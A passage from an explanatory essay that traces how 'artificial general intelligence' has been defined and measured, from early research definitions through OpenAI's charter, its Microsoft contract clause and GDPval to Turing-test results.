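Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* makes a much larger error by dating the term to the mid-twentieth century. According to the article, AGI first meant a computer that could do any human task, including making coffee or fixing a car, and AI researchers adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind. Simon's forecast shows that the goal is that old, but the term John McCarthy coined in 1955 was "artificial intelligence". The coffee example comes from a remark made in 2007, and the car example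 resembles the doubtful quotation from Minsky in *Life* in 1970. The mistake matters because it makes later definitions of AGI look like retreats from an original one.

### What the book's authors meant by it

Pennachin and Goertzel described AGI as software that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of domains and that controls itself, "with its own thoughts, worries, feelings, strengths, weaknesses and predispositions". Gubrud had excluded everything irrelevant to the job, and worries seem irrelevant to any job. Taken literally, this description also brings back Searle's question about minds, which the term AGI was supposed to avoid.

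Their fuller account lists five abilities. An AGI should solve problems without being restricted to one domain, in the sense that a person can, and should probably be especially efficient in some domains. It should use its general and special abilities together, and learn from its surroundings, other systems and teachers. As it gains experience with new types of problem, it should get better at solving them. They emphasized learning most, and wrote that only a system that can learn could achieve intelligence at all.

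The term never required total generality. The two editors observed that human intelligence is "not all that general", because much of it serves particular needs such as vision, movement and social life. For example, people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but much better when the same problem concerns a familiar social situation. Goertzel later conceded that no real system would ever be totally general, and that "general" was therefore a weak point of the name.

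*What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a body that studies advanced AI, imagines joining many of the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI" that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. It wouldn't count as AGI because it couldn't necessarily deal with problems its component programs don't cover, or transfer what it learns in one domain to another. Its unevenness alone wouldn't disqualify it, since people have uneven abilities too.

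The contributors to the book didn't share a definition of intelligence. The editors required only that each author make clear which concept he was using. These concepts led to opposite conclusions about AIXI, a theoretical program by Marcus Hutter that needs infinite computing power and, with it, can solve any problem at least as well as any real machine. Goertzel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, which puts AIXI among the most intelligent programs in the book. Pei Wang, another contributor, defined it as the ability to work and adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. AIXI isn't intelligent by Wang's definition, because it relies on unlimited resources.

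Pennachin and Goertzel tried to accommodate Wang's point with a separate concept, "efficient intelligence". Suppose one program scores 500 on a computer IQ test by running on 5,000 machines, and another scores 100 on a single machine. The first is more intelligent, but the second uses its computing resources far more efficiently. Today's argument over whether a high score still counts when the computing is very expensive continues a disagreement that predates the book.

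### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg, who had suggested the name, worked with Hutter on defining intelligence itself. Their *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Legg and Hutter thought many of these differed only in wording, and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They left out learning because they considered it implied, since an agent that could not learn would fail in most environments.

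They also gave the sentence a mathematical form, which they called universal intelligence:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The agent, π, is the person or program that chooses the actions. An environment, μ, is anything that responds to those actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate with a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in one environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the factor 2^(−K(μ)), so simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

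Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 5 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. An all-rounder that earns half the possible reward in each scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.125 + 0.031), or about 0.20. A specialist that is perfect in the most complicated environment and useless in the others scores only 0.03, but one that is perfect in the simplest scores 0.25. Breadth raises an agent's score, but doing very well in a simple environment can raise it more.

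The formula defines "general" precisely, but it can't settle whether a given machine has reached AGI. No procedure can compute K for every environment, and its value depends on the programming language used for the descriptions. The formula also ranks agents without setting a threshold for human-level intelligence. Adams and colleagues also argue that human intelligence is biased towards the kind of environment in which it develops, and that nobody has managed to describe that kind of environment mathematically in detail. An agent could score well across all conceivable environments and still perform badly in an ordinary human one, such as a kitchen.

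### The employment, coffee and student tests

Other researchers proposed concrete tests. Nils Nilsson wanted to replace the Turing test with an "employment test". In a 2005 article, which Adams and colleagues quote, he claimed that real human-level AI would imply that "most of the tasks that humans perform for pay could be automated". The jobs on Nilsson's lecture slides include housekeeping cleaner as well as receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, so he did not limit the test to desk work.

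Nilsson first required programs to perform the jobs people ordinarily do. Later in his proposal, as MIRI notes, he asked only whether machines were able to do the jobs, not whether anyone had actually automated them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips had. Simon drew the same distinction between what machines can do and what firms will use them for. Nilsson relaxed his standard in print, with a reason, before any machine was close to meeting it.

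Nilsson argued for general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, and against building a special machine for each. But the employment test, like Simon's forecast, does not distinguish between these approaches, because it only counts jobs. MIRI suggested making the test more definite by listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence. It admitted that this was a bit "unfair", since probably no single person could pass all the exams.

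In a 2007 interview, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever be able to walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. He was not proposing a definition of AGI, but Adams and colleagues turned his remark into the coffee test. The robot starts at the front door of a householder with no special knowledge of AI. It has to knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in, then find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

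They chose the task because it would be hard to cheat on. Even a team that loaded the robot with a database of every coffee machine ever made couldn't program every movement for every kitchen in advance. The robot would almost certainly have to learn from examples and practice, as a ten-year-old could in about a week.

On their map of the route to AGI, Adams and his coauthors put the coffee test among seven milestones and Nilsson's standard at the destination. If a robot passes the coffee test and Adams declines to call it AGI, he will be applying the standard he published in 2011. MIRI was more generous, and wrote that "perhaps" a robot able to make the coffee should count as generally intelligent.

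In 2012 Goertzel proposed his own test, the robot student, writing that he would accept a machine as an AGI when it could enrol at a human university, take classes in the same way as people and get its degree. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) gave as an example of a test a robot that can graduate "from elementary school or university". He was listing possible tests rather than announcing a new threshold, but those levels are very different, and a critic could later quote whichever suited the argument.

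Adams and colleagues also described a school test for a student without a body. The student would attend a real high-school class through a virtual world on a screen, and hidden staff could handle speech and gesture recognition if necessary. It would still have to learn from the textbook and get on with its classmates.

| Definition or test | Does it require a body? | Does it require paid work? | Does it require learning? |
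|---|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | It must run physical operations | Yes, in industry and the armed forces | Yes, it must acquire general knowledge |
| Nilsson's employment test, 2005 | Yes, for manual jobs | Yes | Not in the test, though Nilsson wanted it |
| Pennachin and Goertzel, 2007 | No | No | Yes |
| Legg and Hutter, 2007 | No | No | By implication |
| Coffee test, 2011 | Yes | No | Almost certainly, in practice |
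| Robot student, 2012 | Yes | No | Yes |

### Was there an original definition?

Gubrud's definition has the best claim to be the original because it came first. But the people who made the term popular had not read it, so they can't have departed from it. They used the term in their book to name a field of research, which doesn't need a threshold for success. In 2011, Adams and colleagues admitted that AGI researchers still had no consensus on what general intelligence was, and agreed on a practical goal instead.

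Almost all the early definitions required breadth. Gubrud asked for competence in nearly any phase of an operation, Nilsson in most paid tasks, and Legg and Hutter in a wide range of environments. Even the coffee test, which names a single chore, is hard because houses vary. Applying the term to a machine that could only play chess would drop this shared requirement.

Definitions of AGI differed from the start on whether a machine needed a body, had to do paid work or had to learn. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. She may be right about common usage, but definitions that required no body were in print by 2007, four years before Adams and colleagues published the coffee test. A company that leaves out manual work is therefore not necessarily retreating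 from what AGI "originally" meant, and OpenAI's later reference to economically valuable work has a precedent in Nilsson. Similarly, a sceptic who insists that a machine must learn on the job is not adding a new requirement, since Goertzel and Voss had always required learning.

Because the term has no shared original definition, critics can hold people only to their own earlier definitions. MIRI left an unusually clear one in 2013, when it provisionally adopted Nilsson's employment test. It said it expected to choose a new working definition within twenty years, "as AGI draws nearer", but did not indicate whether that definition would be stricter or looser.

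## From any human work to most economically valuable work

### OpenAI's charter

Five years after MIRI adopted Nilsson's employment test, OpenAI, which was trying to build AGI, chose a similar standard. Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) included this wording on 10 April 2018. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Willison (2026) checked the wording against an archived copy and found it unchanged since at least March 2019.

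In the same charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another careful project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first, typically once it had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Defining AGI with a low bar would trigger this promise sooner, so OpenAI had at least one reason not to set the bar low.

The table compares the charter with three earlier standards, in the five respects in which definitions can differ.

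| Standard | Tasks | Share | Humans | Conditions | How to show success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1960 | Work that "a man can do" | All | No level of skill stated | Technically possible, whatever the cost | Not stated |
| Gubrud, 1997 | Industrial and military operations that need human intelligence | "Essentially any phase" | The human brain, in complexity and speed | Able to acquire general knowledge | Not stated |
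| Nilsson, 2005 | Tasks that people do for pay | Most | People who do the job acceptably | Able to do the job, even if nobody automates it | Performance in ordinary jobs |
| OpenAI, 2018 | Economically valuable work | Most | "Humans", whom the machine must outperform | Highly autonomous | Not stated |

The word "most" is the largest concession. Simon predicted machines that could do any work, and Gubrud described ones that could do nearly any phase of an operation, but OpenAI's systems could fail at almost half of economically valuable work and still meet its definition. Nilsson had settled for "most" thirteen years before OpenAI did, when no company was close to selling such a machine.

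The word "most" is also ambiguous, because OpenAI did not say how to measure work. Suppose a firm employs 60 cleaners at $20,000 a year, 30 clerks at $40,000 and 10 lawyers at $200,000, all working the same hours. A machine that outperforms the clerks and the lawyers covers most of the firm's work if we count occupations (two of three) or payroll (73%), but not if we count hours (40%).

"Economically valuable" excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children or cooking for the family. Simon's wording, read literally, includes such work, but Nilsson had already limited his test to tasks people perform for pay. "Valuable" may also mean that work should count in proportion to its value, so that an hour of law worth ten times as much as an hour of cleaning would count ten times as much. If the word only determines which work counts, the two hours count equally.

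OpenAI's word "outperform" sets a harder standard than Simon's or Nilsson's. Simon required only that machines be capable of the work, and Nilsson that they do it acceptably. A machine exactly as good as the typical worker in every occupation would pass Nilsson's test but fail OpenAI's. How much harder OpenAI's standard is depends on which humans it meant, since beating the best accountant is harder than beating the average one. It's also unclear whether a machine outperforms people if its work is slightly worse but costs a hundredth as much.

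None of the three earlier standards required a high degree of autonomy, as OpenAI's charter does. Clerk, the hypothetical system that needed a person on call, could meet Nilsson's standard for many desk jobs but would have trouble meeting the charter's. OpenAI's standard is easier than Simon's because it covers only most economically valuable work, rather than all human work. It is harder than Nilsson's because it requires systems to be highly autonomous and to outperform people.

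### Where the physical work went

Nothing in the charter limits "economically valuable work" to desk work, though people often read it that way. Bricklayers and fruit pickers do such work, and so do nurses when they turn a patient in bed.

Later readers limited the definition to cognitive work. When OpenAI restructured itself in October 2025, Fortune (2025) described the company's public definition as a system able to do most economically valuable "cognitive tasks" as well as a human or better. That paraphrase removes manual work, lets a system qualify by matching humans, and omits autonomy. All three changes make the definition easier to meet, though OpenAI had not changed the wording of its charter.

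The first change alone makes a large difference. In the economy that employed Clerk, 70 of every 100 units of paid work were desk work and 30 were manual. To do most of the work, a system without a body would need to outperform people at more than 50 of the 70 desk units, or about 71% of them. If only desk work counts, it would need just over 35, or half. In an economy where more than half of the work was manual, no system confined to a computer could meet the charter's standard.

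Paraphrases can change the definition in other ways. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* first gives the definition correctly, then restates it as systems that could outperform most humans at economically valuable work, so "most" now describes the people instead of the work. A machine better than 60% of workers in every occupation would meet the second version but might fail the first if "humans" means skilled professionals. Someone who compared the two sentences without checking the charter could accuse OpenAI of a change that a journalist made by accident.

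OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* states the same mission as the charter but defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition doesn't mention work, autonomy or any share of tasks. A system that gave brilliant advice but couldn't do physical work might meet it and still fail the charter's. Both definitions come from the same institution and concern the same target, so they satisfy the first two parts of the check for goalpost-moving. However, OpenAI left the charter unchanged, so the looser summary isn't good evidence of a hidden replacement. It would be better evidence if OpenAI declared success by the summary and ignored the charter.

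### The definition in the Microsoft contracts

The definition began to matter financially in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI. Under what became known as the AGI clause, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI announced at the time that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies".

The 36-page contract became public years later, as an exhibit in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), it defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's wording is almost the same, but it has "systems" instead of "a system". A collection of specialised programs could satisfy the charter, as it could have fulfilled Simon's forecast, but the contract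 seems to require one system that can do most of the work by itself. It is unclear whether the lawyers intended the difference, but a court might have had to rule on it.

The two companies later agreed on a financial definition of AGI, which was easier to measure. In December 2024 the news site The Information, citing documents OpenAI had given to investors, reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

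Second-hand accounts differ on whether this condition replaced the old definition. Willison quotes a summary that mentions only the profits, and asks whether AGI now means $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profits as an additional requirement, so a system would have to both outperform people at most commercially valuable work and be able to earn the money. If that is right, the agreement made the definition stricter. OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

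Hanna and Bender argued that definitions of AGI mostly suit the finances of the organisations building it. In this case, OpenAI and Microsoft had conflicting financial interests. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, because that would free it from obligations to Microsoft. A high threshold protected Microsoft, and OpenAI accepted it while it needed Microsoft's money.

A profit of $100 billion is a poor measure of intelligence. A company could earn that much from a narrow product with enough customers, while a highly intelligent system would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. The reported condition partly avoids the second problem because it requires only that systems be able to generate the profits. But someone then has to judge whether they are able to, and using a sum of money was supposed to remove the need for judgement.

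This wasn't goalpost-moving between the companies, since both agreed to the change. The public was in a different position, because OpenAI was using two standards for AGI and had published only the one in its charter. The unpublished one, in its agreement with Microsoft, decided when AGI would count for commercial purposes. A contract may need a stricter trigger than a mission statement does, but OpenAI could in principle have announced AGI to the world under the charter while telling Microsoft that it hadn't arrived, though it never did so.

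### Who decides, and when it stopped mattering

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide whether it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune. Under the new agreement, which OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October, an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft received a stake of roughly 27% and kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

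Other terms still depended on the panel's verdict. OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, Reuters reported, and would keep doing so until the panel verified AGI. TechRadar observed that the announcement covers the panel in a single sentence. It leaves out who would choose the experts, what evidence they would see and which definition of AGI they would apply.

In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, issued when OpenAI announced new investors, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. They did not quote the definition. An amendment that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April removed much of the reason for defining AGI in the contract. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology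 progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

Willison takes the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and notes that The Verge reached the same conclusion. This is hard to dispute for the payments. But OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI, the panel or the rights to research methods, so an outsider can't be sure that every provision linked to AGI has been removed.

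Reuters compares the old clause with early catastrophe bonds, which pay insurers after a disaster. Vague terms in those bonds led to years of litigation, and the market moved towards triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a named place. OpenAI and Microsoft also ended up with observable triggers, a date and a sum of money, but they did so by dropping AGI from the payment terms rather than by making it measurable. But Reuters also cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI.

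### Altman's doubts about the term

In August 2025, two months before the panel agreement, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder reported. Later that year he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set the goal of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. They said they would "define what that means" rather than try to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI.

There is nothing wrong with openly dropping a vague term, and a dated goal is in some ways an improvement. But according to The Decoder, Altman and Pachocki would supply the new definition when the date arrives, which would let them choose the standard knowing the result. If they publish it well before March 2028, this would not be a problem.

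Altman has not stuck to one position. On a podcast in late 2025 he said that "we built AGI" and that people had hardly noticed, according to Reuters. A few months later he told CNBC that AGI was a "near-term thing", which puts it in the future again, and gave this as his reason for not signing new deals that would end when it arrived. Both statements can't be true under the charter's definition unless he read it differently each time, and he seems not to have said which reading he meant. These remarks are better evidence of unannounced change than anything in the charter itself, though offhand talk on a podcast is a weak basis for a charge against a company.

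OpenAI has since put less emphasis on the term. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes the principles that Altman published in April 2026 as more political and less centred on AGI than the charter. In them, OpenAI promised to be "transparent about when, how, and why" its operating principles change, so anyone can hold it to that promise if it revises its definition of AGI.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, preferred a different economic measure. He dismissed talk of AGI milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking", in Reuters' version of the quote, and said that the real test would be a world economy growing by 10% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles in a little over seven years, whereas Simon forecast that incomes would double in twenty. But growth depends on whether people use the machines as well as on what the machines can do, so a very capable system that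 regulators kept off the market would fail Nadella's test.

### What happens when work becomes cheap

Careful contract drafting can't keep the economic definition of AGI from shifting, because the economy it refers to changes. The computer scientist Togelius (2024), in *On the "economic definition" of AGI*, points out that once a technology outperforms people at some kind of work, that work becomes less valuable, and people mostly stop doing it and find other ways to earn money. Someone living a thousand years ago could hardly have imagined that few people would farm and that many would be financial controllers or rheumatologists. Togelius calls this "kind of the ultimate moving goalpost phenomenon for AI", although it happens without anyone rewording the definition.

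Suppose people spend 100 a year on three kinds of work: 60 on paperwork, 25 on care and 15 on repairs. Machines then become better than people at all of the paperwork. Measured at the old prices, they can now do 60% of the economy's work, which counts as "most".

Now competition cuts the price of paperwork by 90%, and people buy twice as much of it, so they spend 60 × 0.1 × 2 = 12 on it. They spend the other 48 on work that still needs people. Spending on care rises to 45 and on repairs to 20, and 23 goes to new kinds of work. The machines can still do everything they could do before, but their work now accounts for 12% of spending.

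Suppose the machines then master care. Their share briefly rises to 12 + 45 = 57%. Then the price of care also falls by 90%, people buy twice as much, and spending on it drops from 45 to 9. The other 36 moves to repairs and more new work, which leaves the machines' share at 12 + 9 = 21%.

| Stage | Share with first-year weights | Share with current weights |
|---|---|---|
| Machines master paperwork, at old prices | 60% | 60% |
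| Paperwork becomes cheap | 60% | 12% |
| Machines master care, before its price falls | 85% | 57% |
| Care becomes cheap | 85% | 21% |

With current weights and a threshold of 50%, the machines qualify as AGI twice and lose that status twice, even though they never lose an ability. With first-year weights, they qualify once and remain qualified.

The drift depends on how people respond to lower prices. If they had bought ten times as much paperwork at a tenth of the price, they would still have spent 60 on it, and its share would have stayed at 60%. Spending on a task shrinks only when purchases grow by a smaller factor than the price falls. That happened with food, since people can eat only so much, but it need not happen with software or medical advice.

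The natural reply to Togelius is to define AGI by the tasks people did in a given year, weighted by what each was worth that year, and to keep the list and weights fixed. Statistical offices measure inflation in a similar way, by tracking the prices of a set list of goods. When the list becomes outdated, they publish a new one and explain the change, so users can still compare old figures with new ones. Anyone defining AGI could do the same, and an announced revision of this kind would not be goalpost-moving.

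A fixed basket of work can give absurd results when it is old. More than half of English workers once farmed, so by a basket from that period, tractors and combine harvesters outperform people at most economically valuable work. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" would rule out most of these machines, but the example shows that decades of gradual, narrow automation could meet the standard without producing anything that people would recognise as a general machine. A much stricter alternative is to require machines to do most of the valuable work even after prices and jobs have adjusted. To meet that standard, a machine would have to be able to do the work in almost every new occupation that people moved into.

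Togelius finds it "preposterous" to claim that any technology would be better than people at whatever work they invent in response to it. His view fits the history of single-purpose technologies such as the loom, which can't learn new work. It's less clear that it fits AGI, which Goertzel and Voss defined from the start by its ability to learn. If a machine could learn new occupations as fast as people could invent them, people couldn't escape its competition by inventing more.

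His argument also conflates what machines can do with what people continue to do, which Simon kept separate. Comparative advantage might lead people into new jobs, as it led Simon's clerk to type letters, even if machines would do those jobs better. The charter's test is whether machines *outperform* humans, so a job that people still do counts against machines only if people do it better, which current spending on human labour can't establish.

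Togelius's other example is harder to answer. He suggests that a language model taken back to the distant past, with a computer and a large battery, would be of little economic use because it can't sow fields, milk cows or build a boat. The model's share of economically valuable work would be close to zero if tasks were weighted by their value in the medieval economy, and much larger if they were weighted by their value today. Fixing the basket of tasks removes the drift, but someone still has to choose the year. Togelius concludes that AGI is a useless and even misleading concept. His argument doesn't support going that far, since a definition tied to a date can be quite precise. But it does show that "most economically valuable work" is incomplete without a year, such as 2018, and OpenAI's charter gives no date for the economy it refers to.

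### GDPval

OpenAI has built something close to a fixed basket, though it doesn't present the benchmark as a test for AGI. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) describes a set of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The occupations include compliance officers, film editors, concierges and police supervisors. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks from their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI has released 220 of them.

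A model receives a request, often with files attached, and must produce what a professional would deliver, such as a report, slides or a spreadsheet. Experts from the same occupation then compare its work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and pick the one they prefer or call it a tie. The main score is the percentage of comparisons that the model wins or ties. At 50%, its work is roughly as good as the professionals'.

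When OpenAI launched GDPval in 2025, the best model scored just under that line. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 were "already approaching the quality of work produced by industry experts". In later results from the GDPval team, several models scored above 50%, and the best scored roughly 74%.

The 74% score counts ties and averages across occupations, so it doesn't show that a machine can do 74%, or "most", of knowledge work. A model that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anyone. A model could score 75% by winning every comparison in 33 of the 44 occupations and losing every one in the other 11, or by winning three in four comparisons in every occupation. The first model would outperform people in most occupations. A client of the second would prefer the human's work a quarter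 of the time in every occupation, and might not know in advance for which tasks.

The scores are also weak evidence of whether models meet the charter's other conditions. OpenAI describes GDPval as a measure of "real-world knowledge work", so it may cover a police supervisor's paperwork but not making an arrest. The person who wrote the task has already worked out what is needed, which is the difficult part of many jobs, and models did better when given more context. Separate tasks also don't show whether a model can work alone for months, as the charter's phrase "highly autonomous" suggests. According to BusinessGhana, OpenAI admits that the benchmark covers a very limited part of what people do in their jobs.

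More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and runs its own version of the test. On version 2.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. They are based on each model's results against the other models, so they don't measure how often any of them beats a professional. On the usual Elo scale, a nine-point lead means that Opus 5.5 should win about 51% of its comparisons with the runner-up.

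The scores aren't comparable over time either. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked the older Claude Opus 4.8 first with a score of 1890, higher than its successor's score now. The most likely explanation is that the company has since revised the test. Someone who quoted both scores without the test versions could report a decline in the models that never happened.

GDPval is thus a proxy for part of the charter's target, and OpenAI has been fairly open about which part. Using it doesn't narrow the definition of AGI, but citing a GDPval score as proof that OpenAI had built AGI would. That claim would leave out manual work and autonomy, which the charter's definition includes.

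### Two definitions without money

Other researchers avoid the drift by defining AGI without reference to the economy. The best-known attempt is Google DeepMind's 2023 paper *Levels of AGI*, co-written by Shane Legg, who suggested the term to Goertzel. *Levels of AGI* approves of OpenAI's definition for focusing on what a machine does rather than how it works, but objects that some abilities, such as artistic creativity, may have no clear economic value. It adds that a capable machine may earn nothing because laws or customs keep people from using it.

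Their scheme rates performance and generality separately. A system is "Emerging" if it equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled person, and "Competent" if it reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults. "Expert" requires the 90th percentile, "Virtuoso" the 99th, and "Superhuman" outperforming everyone. A system can earn any of these ratings for one narrow task, but to earn it as a general system, it has to reach that level in most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In 2023 the researchers rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI. They thought Competent AGI, which no public system had reached, came closest to what many people had meant by "AGI".

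The levels make it easier to see where people disagree. Clerk matched the average worker in 90% of desk work and the expert in 43%, so if those tasks are a fair sample, it is Competent but not Expert. Two people arguing about whether Clerk is "really" AGI might find that they agree about its level. The weak point is the list of tasks, which the researchers left for others to draw up. They also kept the word "most", so the question of how to count remains.

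In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks and a large group of co-authors, including Marcus, published *A Definition of AGI*. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper lists ten areas, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used account of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from decades of test results. The areas are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each contributes up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI.

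GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing long-term memories, because it could not keep what it learned from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that the total can hide such gaps, since a system with 90% might still be unable to store any new long-term memories.

Equal weights are simple but somewhat arbitrary. Nobody has shown that hearing is exactly as important as reasoning, and other weights would produce other totals. The weights don't matter at 100%, because a system must then have full marks in every area. This standard is therefore far more demanding than one that requires "most", at least across the abilities it covers. But it leaves out manual skill and paid work, so a system could reach 100% and still not meet the definition in OpenAI's charter. A system could also meet the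 charter's definition with a mediocre score for hearing.

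## What happened when machines passed the tests

People still disagree about whether any machine meets a broad definition of AGI, such as the one in OpenAI's charter. Narrower tests have had clearer results, and in several cases their makers wrote down beforehand what a pass would show. When a machine passes a test and people remain unimpressed, there are three likely explanations. The test may have been a poor proxy for the ability it was meant to measure. It may have been compromised by leaked answers, faulty problems or saturation, which is when scores no longer separate systems. Or people may have changed which ability they want.

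### Chess

In 1958, Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Chess has too many continuations for anyone to examine them all, so they expected a good program to pick out a few promising moves, as people do.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ games to 2½ in May 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second on special chips, which is not how a person plays. The 1958 claim depended on the idea that a machine could cope with chess only by selecting which moves to consider, roughly as people do. Deep Blue's win showed that great speed could replace much of that selection.

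Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, is the clearest example of someone who changed his mind. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might be too bored with chess to play. In February 1996, after Deep Blue had won a game in its first match against Kasparov, he told The New York Times, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He did not move the goalposts, because he announced the change and explained that a machine could bypass the thinking a person does. He did, however, drop chess as a test of general intelligence just as a machine was about to master it, when such a change looks most suspicious.

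*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) says that chess, checkers and Go "were not problems that were believed to be essential" to developing an intelligent agent, because most people play them badly and are no less intelligent for it. The reason is a good one, but the statement is wrong about Newell, Shaw and Simon, who treated chess as a serious test in 1958. None of the five researchers behind the 2022 paper had made that earlier claim, so they were not revising a standard of their own, but a reader who knew only their account would not learn that anyone had made it.

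### The Turing test

Alan Turing proposed his imitation game in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to deserve discussion. He conceded that a machine might fail the game because it thought very differently from a person, so failing would prove little. But he thought this objection would not matter if a machine could play well, and a pass would therefore count in its favour.

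Turing's paper contains two possible standards for success. Turing introduced the game with a man who pretends to be a woman, and the first standard is whether a machine in the man's place would fool the interrogator as often. The second is his forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He did not say that fooling 30% of interrogators would prove intelligence, but he predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

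For decades no program came close. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest with expert judges, never awarded its grand prize and ended in 2020, according to *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). In June 2014, the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the test. Goostman posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which excused its poor English and ignorance, and it convinced 33% of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. The organisers had treated Turing's forecast as a pass mark. With only 30 judges, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the result was uncertain even by that standard. Kocijan and colleagues call Goostman "clearly non-intelligent" and cite its victory as a reason to want a better test.

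Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then both at the University of California San Diego, ran a much more careful version. They released their results in 2025 and published the peer-reviewed paper, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, in May 2026. They count a machine as passing if judges pick it as the human at least half the time, which means the judges do no better than chance.

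*Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the first two experiments used 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform, with five minutes for each pair of chats. Some models received only a description of the game, while others received a "persona" prompt telling them to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang. A third experiment, with 205 new participants, allowed fifteen minutes.

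| System and instructions | Minutes | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 5 | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 5 | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 5 | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot | 5 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 21% |
| GPT-5, with persona | 15 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, with persona | 15 | 56% |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% |

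Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late, since GPT-4.5 fooled more than 30% of judges even without a persona. Only the models with a persona met the stricter standard of 50%. The game plainly rewards something other than intelligence. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score without making it any better at reasoning, and ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, though it is not more intelligent. Judges looked for typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal manner.

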